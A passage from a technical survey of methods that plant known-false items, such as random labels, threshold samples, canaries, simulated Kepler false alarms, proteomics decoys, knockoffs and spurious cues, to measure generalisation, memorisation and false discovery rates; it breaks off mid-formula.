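*RATT* ("Randomly Assign, Train and Track"; Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2021) used random labels to obtain a generalisation guarantee that can work for a large network. Suppose a team has 40,000 correctly labelled photographs of cats and dogs and 10,000 unlabelled ones from the same source. The team labels the 10,000 by coin flip, trains a classifier on all 50,000, and records its error on each part. A low error on the clean part and an error near 50% on the random part mean the classifier has learned the real pattern without memorising the coin flips.

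Theorem 1 of the paper turns these two numbers into a bound. With n clean examples, m random ones and probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ E_clean + 1 − 2E_random + (√2·E_random + 2 + m/2n)·√(ln(4/δ) / m).

Suppose the classifier gets 2% of the clean examples wrong and its predictions differ from 48% of the random labels. About half of the random labels are correct, because they were chosen by coin flip. Its error on these should also be about 2%, because they are correctly labelled photographs from the same source as the clean examples. Its error on the wrong labels must then be about 94%, since the average of 2% and 94% is 48%.

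With only two classes, the classifier gives the right answer whenever it disagrees with a wrong label. It therefore classified about 94% of the wrongly labelled photographs correctly, even though training pushed it towards the wrong answer on every one. Without that push, it should do at least as well on new photographs, so its true error should be at most about 6%. The formula gives the same figure without its last term (0.02 + 1 − 0.96).

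Garg and colleagues prove their theorem for the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the combined training data. They compare it with the classifier that would be best if the whole population of possible wrong labels replaced the wrong labels in the training data. Apart from chance variation, the trained classifier fits the wrong labels it trained on at least as well as the comparison classifier fits wrong labels in general. Its error on the wrong labels in training is therefore a lower limit for its error on new wrong labels, which gives an upper limit for its error on true labels.

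The last term in the theorem allows for chance. At 95% confidence it adds 5.9 points here:

| Error on clean part | Error on random part | Bound before chance term | Chance term | Bound on true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48% | 6% | 5.9 points | 11.9% |
| 2% | 10% | 82% | 4.7 points | 86.7% |

In the second row, the classifier has memorised most of the coin flips, and the bound is useless because guessing would give an error of 50%. The classifier may still be good, but this test can no longer show it. With 1,000 random examples instead of 10,000, the bound in the first row would rise to about 24%.

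The formula does not include the size of the network. Garg and colleagues also proved that, apart from a chance term, 1 − 2E_random is never larger than the Rademacher complexity. This makes sense because the complexity measures how well the best rule could fit random labels, while RATT measures how well one trained classifier fit them.

The bound needs an extra assumption for deep networks, because their training does not find the classifier with the fewest mistakes. Garg and colleagues assume that a network's error on the wrong labels it trained on is no higher than its error on new wrong labels, again apart from chance. They prove a similar result for linear models trained in the usual step-by-step way, provided that removing one example rarely changes the predictions. They argue that the assumption is plausible for deep networks, and the bound held in all their experiments.

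The tightness of the bound depends on when training stops. A network that trains long enough to memorise the random labels gets no useful guarantee, so the method relies on early learning. When the language model BERT was trained with early stopping to judge whether film reviews were positive, its guaranteed accuracy was 79.8% and its actual accuracy was 88.0%. It could have reached 92.5% without the random labels. The ten-class results are weaker than they first appear. For one network on CIFAR-10, Garg and colleagues report a predicted accuracy of 76.4% and an actual accuracy of 88.9%, but the prediction omits the chance term. Including it lowers the guarantee to 45.7%.

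A team that can get correct labels for its 10,000 extra photographs should probably test the classifier on them. A standard bound would then add only about 1.2 points to the measured error. RATT is useful in practice when labels are scarce, and Garg and colleagues do not recommend it as a general replacement for such testing. RATT also assumes that new data resemble the training data. The tissue classifier that had learned to recognise hospitals by their colours could have passed RATT if the unlabelled slides had the same bias.

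### Threshold samples for finding wrong labels

Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, injected wrong labels to find the ones already in a dataset. Their method starts from the scores a network gives to each class before turning them into probabilities. An example's margin is the score of its assigned class minus the highest score of any other class:

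M(x, y) = z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i.

The area under the margin, or AUM, is the average of this margin over all T rounds of training:

AUM(x, y) = (M₁ + M₂ + … + M_T) / T.

If a photograph of a bird is labelled "dog", training on that photograph raises its "dog" score, while training on correctly labelled birds raises its "bird" score. With the correct label, both would raise its "bird" score. If "dog" scores 1 and "bird" scores 4 early in training, the mislabelled photograph's margin is −3. The margin may rise to +1 by the time the network has memorised the label, but its average over training remains low.

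A low AUM suggests that an example is mislabelled, but the right cut-off varies between datasets. On CIFAR-100 with 40% wrong labels, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images had a negative AUM, so zero would be a poor cut-off. Pleiss and colleagues therefore created known errors for comparison. In a dataset with N examples and c classes, they moved N/(c + 1) random examples into an extra class that does not exist. For 45,000 images in 100 classes, this gives about 446 threshold samples. Using a non-existent class ensures that all these labels are wrong, whereas a random real label might accidentally correct an existing mistake.

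The network trains on this altered dataset for roughly half of a normal run, stopping before it memorises many of the difficult examples. The cut-off is the 99th percentile of the threshold samples' AUMs, and the method flags all remaining examples with AUMs at or below it. A second run with different threshold samples checks the examples that had fake labels in the first run.

The results were among the best for this kind of method in 2020. On WebVision50, which has about 100,000 images from web searches, the method removed 17.8% of the training data and lowered the test error from 21.4% to 19.8%. On CIFAR-100 it removed 13% and lowered the error from 33.0% to 31.8%. Probably fewer than 13% of the labels in CIFAR-100 were wrong, so many of the discarded images were presumably just ambiguous. On ImageNet, removing the flagged images raised the error from 24.2% to 24.4%.

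Pleiss and colleagues also found a case where the cut-off fails. Suppose 40% of birds have the label "dog" and none have any other wrong label. The network learns to give a typical bird about a 40% chance of being a dog, so the mislabelled birds have fairly high margins. When there are ten real classes, the network gives a threshold sample's fake class a chance of only about one in eleven. The threshold samples then have much lower margins than the real errors, and the method misses most of the errors. With this kind of noise on CIFAR-10, the method gave a test error of 41.3%, compared with 43.7% for ordinary training and 16.0% for the best competitor. At a noise rate of 20%, it still worked well.

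*Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) describes AUM as one of two prominent approaches to finding label errors. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) ranked examples by AUM and flagged as many examples as there were wrong labels. They also tried a variant that averages the network's probabilities over training before computing the margin. The table gives the share of wrong labels each version missed.

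| Dataset and type of error | Wrong labels | Missed by AUM | Missed by variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 20% | 7.1% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-100, uniform | 20% | 9.0% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100, each class flips to one other | 20% | 22.2% | 17.7% |
| CIFAR-10N, human | 9% | 23.9% | 23.4% |
| CIFAR-10N, human | 40% | 13.1% | 12.6% |
| Clothing1M, web | 38% | 29.1% | 28.4% |
| Food-101N, web | 19% | 37.7% | 35.1% |

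Because the number of flags equals the number of errors, every missed error means one false alarm. On Food-101N, a set of food photographs from the web, 37.7% of the images that AUM flagged therefore had correct labels. AUM was still better than most of the alternatives, and the variant was more consistent. But the benchmark tests only the ranking, not the cut-off, because it assumes that the tester knows how many labels are wrong. Threshold samples are meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

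*Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) points out that the cut-off depends on the fake errors resembling the real ones. This survey tested AUM and other detectors on text and tables, and none was clearly the best. A detector's results on uniform noise also did not predict its results on errors from imperfect labelling rules, which is a serious problem for a method whose reference errors are random.

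Such detectors may not work at all on some datasets. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of 400,000 scanned documents, found frequent errors that followed consistent patterns, because nobody had specified the boundaries between the categories. A network trained on these labels learns the mistakes as if they were rules and becomes confident in them. The audit demonstrated this weakness in CleanLab's method and argues that AUM shares it, so it used human reviewers to estimate the error rate.

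### Canaries

A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, so a tester can measure its memorisation without labels. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) inserted random sequences, which they called canaries, into training text and checked whether the model had learned them. One canary was "The random number is 281265017". No other text could help a model predict those digits, so a model that assigns them a higher probability than other digits must have memorised them.

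The model's probability for the canary is hard to interpret alone, because it depends on the model and the type of text. Carlini and colleagues therefore compared it with the probabilities of all the other numbers they might have inserted. They sorted the candidates from most to least probable and noted the canary's rank. If R is the set of candidates,

exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank).

Each additional point of exposure halves the number of guesses that someone with access to the model would need to find the secret. A four-digit code has 10,000 candidates. A canary at rank 5,000 has an exposure of 1, which is typical for a model that has memorised nothing. Rank 100 gives 6.6, and rank 1 gives the maximum of 13.3. The nine-digit canary ranked first among a billion candidates, with an exposure of about 30. The model assigned it roughly 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed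 from it by one digit.

A model may not produce a secret when asked, even if the secret has the top rank. After "The random number is", the most probable next digit was 0, although the canary began with 2. Choosing the most probable digit each time would have missed the canary, but a more careful search could find it. When there are too many candidates to rank, testers estimate the exposure from a sample.

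Even a small model can memorise a single example. Carlini and colleagues added one sentence with a made-up social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a network with about 600,000 parameters on the text. The network could complete the number when given its first few digits. The usual precautions against overfitting did not prevent this, and in one experiment memorisation, measured as exposure, peaked just as the model reached its best performance on new text. Stopping training early works better against random image labels, probably because similar images with correct labels contradict them, whereas nothing in the financial news contradicted the made-up number. Only differentially private training, which adds noise and limits the influence of any single example, eliminated the memorisation, and it made the model somewhat less accurate.

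Google used the test on Smart Compose, a feature that suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on the emails of millions of users. The model showed no sign of memorising canaries that appeared only once among a billion sequences. Even when a canary was inserted 10,000 times, its exposure was only about 10, too low for the researchers' methods to extract it.

*SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, notes that canaries suit language better than most other kinds of data, and that each data owner has to design new ones. Researchers have nevertheless adapted canaries to other kinds of data. For example, *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) uses them to audit models that predict people's movements.

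### How the design of a canary changes the result

Canaries are still used to test large language models, and Google reported a canary test when it released PaLM 2. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) investigated how much the results depend on the canaries themselves. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, trained the company's open model GPT-OSS-20B to sort bank customers' questions by topic. They added 64 canaries, each with an invented customer name and a four-digit code that the model had to include in its answer.

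In one version, the customer's question also contained the code. When the researchers hid the code and asked again, the median exposure was below 1.2, about the level of chance, even after 64 repetitions. In the other version, "[redacted]" replaced the code in the question, and exposure reached the maximum of 13.3 after 16 repetitions. The first model had learned to copy the code from the question, and when the researchers put a different code there, it always repeated the new one. It had produced each secret many times in training without having to memorise it, whereas the second model could give the right answer only by associating the code with the rest of the question.

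When the question gave the code as a chain of fruit names, which the model could in principle decode, the results were generally in between. The model memorised more when the secret was harder to work out from the question. An audit that uses only visible codes could therefore make a model look safe when it would reveal other secrets.

Timing mattered too. Schwarzschild and colleagues placed eight repetitions of each canary in the first, middle or last fifth of training. They compared a constant learning rate, which is the size of the steps by which training changes the model, with one that shrank over time:

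| Placement | Median exposure, constant rate | Median exposure, shrinking rate |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 3.7 | 8.8 |
| Middle fifth | 8.7 | 8.2 |
| Last fifth | 13.3 | 1.3 |

With a constant learning rate, the model memorised the most recent canaries best. With a shrinking learning rate, it hardly memorised the last canaries, because training was barely changing the model by the time they appeared.

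The canaries also affected one another. Those that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 when all the others appeared four times, but reached the maximum when some of the others appeared more often. Perhaps the frequent canaries taught the model the general task of linking a name to a code, which made the rare ones easier to learn. Testers often insert canaries at several frequencies in one run to find out how many repetitions a model needs to memorise a secret, as Carlini and colleagues suggested. In such a run, the frequent canaries can make the rare ones look easier to memorise than they would be on their own. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend repeating the test with the secret visible, hidden and replaced, and with different timings and sets of canaries, before applying the result to real private data.

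## Known false items used to count a system's false positives

Testers can use known false items to estimate how many of a system's findings are wrong, as well as to set a cut-off with threshold samples. They first measure the false positive rate, as in the spam filter example. Suppose a tester adds essays written under supervision, and so known to be honest, to a set of 10,000 student essays. A plagiarism detector flags 2% of the added essays and 300 of the original 10,000. If nearly all of the 10,000 are honest, the detector wrongly flags about 2% of them, so about 200 of the 300 flags are wrong.

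The false discovery proportion is the share of false items in one particular list, here about two thirds. The false discovery rate is its average over repetitions of the whole procedure:

FDR = average of (false items accepted / all items accepted),

where the fraction counts as zero if the system accepts nothing. A single list can be better or worse than the rate suggests.

As with the spam filter, the estimate assumes that the system accepts the added false items at the same rate as the natural ones. The tester also needs to know roughly how many natural false items there are. Astronomers have estimated that number from the signals their software rejects, while protein researchers create one fake item for each real one.

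### Kepler's simulated false alarms

NASA's Kepler space telescope recorded the brightness of about 200,000 stars in one patch of sky for four years. A planet that passes in front of its star dims it slightly at regular intervals, so software searched the recordings for periodic dips. Eclipsing pairs of stars and faults in the telescope's electronics also cause such dips. *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII* (Thompson, Coughlin and colleagues, 2017) describes how a program called the Robovetter sorted 32,534 of these signals for the final catalogue, which lists 4,034 planet candidates. The program applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the dips have the right shape and whether they come from the target star rather than a neighbour. With a few exceptions, it rejects any signal that fails one test.

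Because the vetting was automatic, the team could run the same tests on simulated signals. They added an artificial transit to the pixel data of each of 146,294 stars to measure completeness, the share of real transits that survive (one minus the false negative rate). Among the injected transits that the search software found, the Robovetter kept more than 85% of those with periods under 100 days. For weak signals with periods of 200 to 500 days around Sun-like stars, it kept 76.7%.

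False alarms from the instrument are harder to simulate because nobody has a full model of the telescope's faults. The team instead altered the real recordings in two ways that hide the planets but keep much of the noise. Inversion turns each star's brightness curve upside down, so a transit becomes a brightening, which the software ignores, while wave-like electronic noise looks much the same. Scrambling puts the fourth year of data first, followed by the third, second and first. This breaks the regular timing of real transits, but unrelated glitches can still line up by chance and look like a planet's repeated transits.

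Neither method reproduces every kind of false alarm. When a cosmic ray damages a pixel, the recorded brightness drops suddenly, and inversion turns the drop into a jump. Scrambling disrupts a type of electronic noise that recurs with the telescope's 372-day orbit. Thompson and colleagues therefore combined the two sets. They first removed stars with known eclipses or possible planets, because the Robovetter easily recognises upside-down eclipses and including them would have exaggerated its success. They also checked whether simulated and real false alarms failed the same tests. The proportions were similar overall but differed by as much as 40% for some ranges of orbital period.

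### The reliability formula and Kepler-452b

Let E be the share of simulated false alarms that the Robovetter rejects, which Thompson and colleagues call its effectiveness. If it rejects N_rejected signals in the real data, the real data contain about N_rejected/E false alarms. The number that slipped through is the difference, N_rejected/E − N_rejected. Dividing this by the number of accepted signals and subtracting the result from one gives the reliability, the share of candidates that are not false alarms:

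R = 1 − (N_rejected / N_accepted) × (1 − E) / E.

In the catalogue, "false positives" are the rejected signals, although the term usually means wrongly accepted ones. Reliability was above 98% for periods under 100 days, but only 50.5% for weak signals with periods of 200 to 500 days around Sun-like stars.

These low figures affected one of Kepler's best-known discoveries. In 2015 astronomers announced Kepler-452b, a planet about 1.6 times as wide as the Earth, which orbits a Sun-like star in roughly a year. They were 99.76% confident that it was a planet, but their calculation considered only eclipsing stars as an alternative and left out instrument noise. In *Kepler's Earth-like Planets Should Not Be Confirmed Without Independent Detection* (2018), Mullally, Thompson and colleagues, who had all worked on the catalogue, applied the reliability formula to weak signals with periods between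 200 and 500 days.

The Robovetter rejected 98.3% of the simulated false alarms in this range. Of the 3,341 signals in the real data, it rejected 3,274 and accepted 67. The formula implies that about 56 of the 67 were false alarms, leaving 11 real signals and a reliability of 16%. A rejection rate of 98.3% is too low here because false alarms outnumber real signals by about 300 to one. To reach 99% reliability while keeping all 11 real signals, the Robovetter could accept only about one false alarm in 30,000.

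Mullally and colleagues then tried to strengthen the case for the planet. Restricting the sample to quieter, Sun-like stars raised the reliability to about 50%. Counting only candidates that the Robovetter scored at least as highly as Kepler-452b raised it to 92%. But the 92% figure rests on nine candidates, and it would have changed by eight percentage points if one more simulated false alarm had got through. The usual standard for confirming a planet is 99%, so the team concluded that Kepler-452b was still only a candidate. The planet may still exist, and they recommended observing the transits with another instrument, which would not share Kepler's faults.

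Burke and Mullally (2019), in *Re-Evaluating Small Long-Period Confirmed Planets From Kepler*, reached the same conclusion about Kepler-452b. They found that five other planets might also fall below 99% when they allowed for variations in data processing.

False alarms matter even more for estimates of how common planets are. *A Probabilistic Approach to Kepler Completeness and Reliability for Exoplanet Occurrence Rates* (Bryson, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) estimated the number of planets within 20% of the Earth's size and orbital period around stars like the Sun or somewhat cooler. Correcting for reliability lowered the estimate from 0.034 to 0.015 per star. Astronomers have since adapted the method for TESS, a later planet-hunting telescope. *LEO-Vetter* (2025) reduced about 20,000 signals from small, cool stars to 172 candidates. In simulations, it had 91% completeness and 97% reliability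 against false alarms.

### Decoys in protein research

Researchers identify the proteins in a sample by cutting them into short chains called peptides and measuring the masses of the peptides' fragments. Each measurement produces a spectrum, and a search program compares it with the peptides in a database to find the best match. Some of these matches are wrong, because the right peptide may be missing from the database or the spectrum may be too noisy.

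The program therefore also searches decoys, which are real peptide sequences in reversed or shuffled order. The decoys compete with the real sequences for each spectrum. If a wrong match is equally likely to land on either kind, the number of decoys above a given score estimates the number of wrong real sequences above it. The program ranks all matches by score and goes as far down the list as it can while

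(D + 1) / T ≤ α,

where D is the number of decoys so far, T the number of real sequences and α the desired false discovery rate. A list with 1,000 real sequences and 9 decoys would just meet a target of 1%. The program then discards the decoys and reports the rest.

This procedure provably controls the false discovery rate if a wrong match is at least as likely to be a decoy as a real sequence, whatever its score and independently of the other matches. Wrong matches between similar peptides from related proteins break this assumption, because a spectrum from one peptide may fit the other very well, while a shuffled sequence would rarely fit as closely.

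### Entrapment as a test of the decoys

The search program uses decoys to estimate its own error rate, so testers need a separate way to check that estimate. In an entrapment experiment, they add a second set of false sequences to the database, which the program treats as real. These sequences may come from a species that is not in the sample, or from shuffling. The program generates decoys for the whole enlarged database and reports its discoveries. The testers then count how many came from the entrapment set.

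Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, worked out what that count implies. Let N_E be the number of entrapment discoveries, N_T the number of ordinary ones, and r the size of the entrapment set divided by that of the ordinary database. Then

lower bound = N_E / (N_T + N_E)

upper bound = N_E(1 + 1/r) / (N_T + N_E).

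The lower bound counts only the errors the testers can see. The upper bound adds the errors they expect among the ordinary discoveries. It tends to be too high because some ordinary peptides really are in the sample, which leaves fewer that the program could report falsely. Both bounds are estimates, so either can fall on the wrong side of the true figure by chance, especially in small datasets.

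Suppose a program reports 10,000 discoveries at a stated false discovery rate of 1%, and 100 of them are entrapment sequences. If the databases are the same size, r is 1, so the lower bound is 1% and the upper bound is 2%. The true rate could be anywhere from the stated 1% to twice that, so the experiment is inconclusive. With 50 entrapment discoveries, the upper bound would be 1%, which supports the stated rate. With 150, the lower bound would be 1.5%, which is evidence against it.

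Many researchers have treated the lower bound as the error rate itself. In the example, they would have reported exactly 1% and declared the program sound. Others divided the entrapment discoveries by the ordinary ones, after adjusting for database size. That gives 100/9,900, or 1.01%, which is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Wen and colleagues reviewed 17 published analyses and found only three whose method could show that a program controlled its error rate. Two of those three used the lower bound, but with entrapment sets at least five times the size of the ordinary database, which makes the two bounds almost equal. The drawback of a very large entrapment set is that the program searches a database quite unlike the one it will normally use.

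Wen and colleagues paired each ordinary peptide with a shuffled version of itself to narrow the gap between the bounds. An entrapment discovery counts once if its partner scored higher, twice if its partner missed the cut-off, and three times if its partner passed the cut-off but scored lower. If 100 entrapment discoveries fall into these three groups as 38, 60 and 2, the count is 38 + 120 + 6 = 164, and the upper bound falls from 2% to 1.64%.

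One test of the method used a mixture of 18 known proteins. The mixture's peptides were hidden among 636 times as many from the castor bean, so almost any error among the ordinary discoveries would be a castor peptide. The paired estimate closely matched the direct count of errors.

The method supported several established programs for data-dependent acquisition, in which the instrument selects peptides to break up one at a time. In data-independent acquisition, the instrument breaks up many peptides together, which makes the spectra harder to untangle. Wen and colleagues tested three popular programs for such data at a stated rate of 1%, EncyclopeDIA on four datasets and the other two on ten. The table shows how many datasets received each verdict.

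| Program and level | Controlled | Inconclusive | Not controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIA-NN, peptides | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Spectronaut, peptides | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| EncyclopeDIA, peptides | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| DIA-NN, proteins | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Spectronaut, proteins | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| EncyclopeDIA, proteins | 0 | 0 | 4 |

None of the programs consistently controlled the false discovery rate. Most protein-level violations were modest, with an actual rate of perhaps 1.5 to 3%, but EncyclopeDIA's was between 6.7% and 9.1% on one dataset. Peptide-level results were worst on single-cell data, where DIA-NN reported 48% more discoveries than it would have with a cut-off that kept the paired estimate at 1%. Such errors also distort comparisons between programs, because a program that underestimates its false discovery rate will seem to find more.

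Some critics consider it circular to test shuffled decoys with shuffled entrapment sequences. If both differ from natural errors in the same way, the test will miss the problem. This objection is reasonable when a system passes the test, but it hardly matters when a system fails, because the lower bound requires only that the entrapment sequences be absent from the sample. Wen and colleagues also found little difference between shuffled and foreign sequences where they compared the two. Newer work has begun using the corrected formulas. In 2026, *ProjDIA* reported the raw entrapment rate separately from the upper bound, and *Carafe2 enables high quality in silico spectral library generation* gave both bounds.

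### Classifiers that learn from decoys

Many search programs re-rank their matches with a classifier before counting the decoys. *Rescoring Peptide Spectrum Matches* describes the best-known one, Percolator, which trains a new classifier on each dataset, using the decoy matches as negative examples and the high-scoring real sequences as positive ones. This finds more peptides, but the decoys are then used both to train the classifier and to estimate how many errors remain.

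Using decoys both to train a classifier and to estimate its errors can make the estimate too low if the classifier memorises individual decoys or learns some quirk that only decoys have. It will then rank decoys lower without ranking natural errors lower. Suppose a list of 1,000 real sequences contains 10 errors, and 10 decoys score as highly. If training removes six of the decoys and none of the errors, the ratio of decoys to real sequences falls from 1% to 0.4%, although the list still contains 10 errors.

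Percolator's main safeguard is cross-validation. *Fast and Accurate Protein False Discovery Rates on Large-Scale Proteomics Data Sets* explains that it splits the matches into three parts and scores each with a classifier trained on the other two. But one peptide often produces several spectra, and these can end up in different parts. The classifier may then score a spectrum after learning from another spectrum that the same peptide is a decoy. Entrapment can reveal this leak, even with shuffled sequences, because the classifier is never given the entrapment labels. *Disc-Hub*, a software package for comparing training methods, does a similar check by comparing the error rate estimated from decoys with one measured using peptides from thale cress, a plant.

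The Kepler team faced a milder version of the problem. They used the inverted and scrambled data both to help choose the Robovetter's thresholds and to measure its effectiveness. They adjusted the final thresholds by hand, using known planets and known false signals as well, so any bias may be small, but it would make the catalogue look more reliable than it is.

### Two-step searches and fusion entrapment

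Decoys can also become unrepresentative when a program filters its database. Samples from the human gut contain proteins from so many microbes that researchers may have to search a catalogue of nearly ten million sequences. A common shortcut is to search everything once, keep the proteins with at least two matching peptides, and search again among those. Proteins in the sample pass this filter easily, but decoys pass only by chance, so few decoys remain in the second search. Most wrong matches are then to real sequences, and the program underestimates its errors.

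An ordinary entrapment test misses this, because the filter removes the entrapment sequences too. Yi and Fu (2026), in *Fusion Entrapment Enables Unbiased Assessment of False Discovery Rate Control*, solved the problem by linking each entrapment sequence to a real one, so that the filter keeps both or neither. They used 100 simulated datasets of about 30,000 spectra each, with a third of the spectra coming from proteins missing from the database so that there were many chances for error. The usual two-step search seemed to control its error rate when tested with separate entrapment, but the true rate was higher than the estimate. With linked entrapment, the estimate closely matched the true rate, and the search failed the test.

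Yi and Fu applied the same repair to the decoys by linking each real sequence to its decoy during filtering. The two-step search then passed the linked entrapment test on two sets of gut samples and found 25.7% and 52.1% more peptides than a single search at the same stated error rate. This search is therefore useful as long as the filter treats real and fake sequences alike.

### Knockoff variables

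Fake items can also help researchers decide which variables matter, such as which of many HIV mutations make the virus resistant to a drug. In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Knockoffs*, Barber and Candès (2015) create a fake variable, called a knockoff, for each real one, then compare how well the real and fake variables explain the outcome.

The competition is fair only if an irrelevant real variable has no advantage over its knockoff. Barber and Candès therefore construct the knockoffs without using the outcome, and give them the same correlations with one another as the real variables have. Each knockoff also has the same correlation as its original with every other real variable. Its correlation with the original itself should be as low as possible, because the method could not tell a near-copy from the original.

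Next, a statistical method scores the importance of every variable. One option is the lasso, a form of regression that brings variables into the model gradually, so that early entry indicates importance. For each pair, let W be the higher of the two scores, with a plus sign if the real variable won and a minus sign if the knockoff won. For an irrelevant variable the sign is a coin flip, so large negative values show how many large positive values are probably due to luck. The procedure selects the real variables with W ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

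(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

where q is the desired false discovery rate. If 50 real variables and 4 knockoffs win with scores of at least t, the ratio is 5/50, or 10%. This is essentially the rule for counting decoys. The added 1 matters for the guarantee: without it, one simulation with strongly correlated variables had a false discovery rate of 26.7% at a target of 20%.

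A simpler way to make fake variables is to shuffle the rows of the data, so that each patient gets another patient's values. Sesia, Sabatti and Candès (2018), in *Rejoinder*, use two variables to show why this fails. Suppose X₁ affects the outcome and X₂ does not, but the two have a correlation of ½. X₂ then tends to rise and fall with the outcome because X₁ does. A shuffled copy of X₂, or a fake variable made of independent random numbers, is almost unrelated to both X₁ and the outcome, so X₂ would nearly always look more important than the fake. A knockoff of X₂ keeps the correlation of ½ with X₁ and is as likely as X₂ to be chosen by mistake.

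Barber and Candès compared knockoffs with shuffled variables in a simulation with 100 variables, 30 of them relevant, and a correlation of 0.3 between every pair. With a target false discovery rate of 20%, the actual rate was 12.3% for knockoffs and 45.6% for shuffled variables. Shuffling is still a reasonable way to test whether any of the variables are related to the outcome, because if none are, there is no relevant variable for the irrelevant ones to be correlated with.

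The original knockoff guarantee applies to linear models with at least as many observations as variables. A later version drops the linear model but requires knowing the variables' joint distribution. Geneticists have good models of this distribution for DNA, and Sesia and colleagues report that knockoffs usually tolerate some error in the model, though in some known cases a wrong model produces too many false discoveries. Knockoffs also have little power when two genetic variants are nearly identical in the sample. Sesia and colleagues regard this as a limit of the data that no method could overcome, and suggest testing such variants as a group.

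## Misleading cues planted in training data

A training set can mislead a model even if every label in it is correct. If nearly all the photographs of cows show grass, a network may learn to recognise grass instead of cows. Testers study this problem by planting cues, such as the word "lantern" in a spam filter's training emails. They make the cue appear with one class at a set rate in the training set, then break that correlation in the test set.

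### Coloured digits, birds and dogs

Colored MNIST, the simplest well-known example, consists of handwritten digits sorted into two classes and coloured so that colour usually goes with class. The usual version, which *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) describes, has three sets of images. A classifier that used only colour would score 90% on the first, 80% on the second and 10% on the third, where the link between colour and class is reversed. Standard methods also had high accuracy on the first two sets and poor accuracy on the third. Adding a set in which colour indicated the right class 70% of the time hardly helped, but adding one in which it indicated the wrong class 80% of the time brought the worst score much closer to the others.

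The Waterbirds dataset consists of pictures of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto photographs of water or land. In most of the training images, the background matches the type of bird. The test measures how well a model classifies birds on mismatched backgrounds, such as a waterbird on land.

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) built *Spawrious* to be a harder and more realistic test. They used an image generator to make about 152,000 pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds, and a captioning program to discard pictures that did not seem to contain a dog. The dataset has two designs, each with three levels of difficulty.

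In the one-to-one design, each breed has its own background. In the easy version, 97% of the bulldogs in one training set and 87% in the other are in a desert. The dachshunds are mostly in a jungle, the labradors on dirt and the corgis in snow. The remaining dogs of every breed are on a beach, so the beach gives no information about the breed. The rates differ between the two training sets so that training methods can use the difference as evidence that the link between breed and background is unstable. In the test set the breeds swap backgrounds, so every labrador, for example, is in the desert.

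In the many-to-many design, each pair of breeds shares two backgrounds. Bulldogs and dachshunds might appear on dirt and in the jungle, and labradors and corgis in snow and on the beach. The background narrows the choice to two breeds, but the network still has to use the dog's appearance to tell them apart. The test set swaps the backgrounds of the two pairs. This design is harsher in one respect, because the training data contain no exceptions, such as a bulldog in snow.

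Networks scored 98 to 99% on new images with the same backgrounds as in training. When the backgrounds changed, an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a common image network, scored 77.5% on the easy one-to-one version and 58.7% on the hard many-to-many version. Guessing would give 25%, so the network had learned something about the dogs, but its errors depended on the backgrounds. In the hard one-to-one version, for instance, it labelled bulldogs on mountains "dachshund" because most dachshunds in training had been on mountains.

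### Worst-group accuracy

With two classes and two backgrounds, there are four groups of images. Here is an invented result for 1,000 test photographs, in which 95% of the birds of each class have the matching background:

| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 475 | 470 | 98.9% |
| Waterbird on land | 25 | 10 | 40.0% |
| Landbird on land | 475 | 471 | 99.2% |
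| Landbird on water | 25 | 9 | 36.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 960 | 96.0% |

The average accuracy is 96%, but the worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the four group scores, is 36%. A classifier that ignored the birds and used only the background would score 95% overall and 0% in its worst group. A classifier that recognised 94% of the birds in every group would score 94% on both measures, giving it the lowest average of the three but by far the highest worst-group accuracy.

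Worst-group accuracy requires someone to label the cue in every test image, and it often depends on very few images. If a model classifies 9 of 25 images correctly, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 20% to 55%. Taking the lowest of several uncertain scores also tends to make a model look slightly worse than it is. Testers can avoid most of these problems by building a test set with many images in every group. Small groups are harder to avoid in the validation data, which testers use to choose settings. With only two validation images in a rare group, as in the tissue data from Delzer and Bender, the group's score can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

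### Why training favours the cue

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of how far the model's predictions are from the labels. A model that gives both classes an even chance has a loss of 0.69 on every image. Suppose it learns the background rule, which reduces the loss to 0.05 on the 95% of images that fit the rule but raises it to 3 on the other 5%. The average is then 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 3, or about 0.20. Learning to recognise the birds could reduce the average by at most another 0.20, and most of that would come from the 5% of images that break the rule. A large network can also remove this remaining loss by memorising those images.

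Delzer and Bender's networks seem to have memorized the training images that contradicted the misleading cue. In one task, the network had to judge the brightness of a small square, and the brightness of the background predicted the class in 98% of the images. Each of the rare groups, where it didn't, had eight training images. The network classified all of these correctly, but its worst-group accuracy on new images was 1.8%.

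Networks also tend to rely on whichever feature is easier to learn. When Delzer and Bender correlated a watermark's opacity with whether a person was smiling, worst-group accuracy was 7.3%. When the class was blond hair and the cue was the person's gender, it was 38.2%. Recognising gender means combining many details of a face, so it is harder to learn as a shortcut than a watermark.

For linear classifiers, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, derive such a preference mathematically. They consider a classifier that gives a weight to each of the features a network has already computed. If some choice of weights separates the classes perfectly, training with little or no penalty on large weights tends towards the solution of

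minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w · xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example i,

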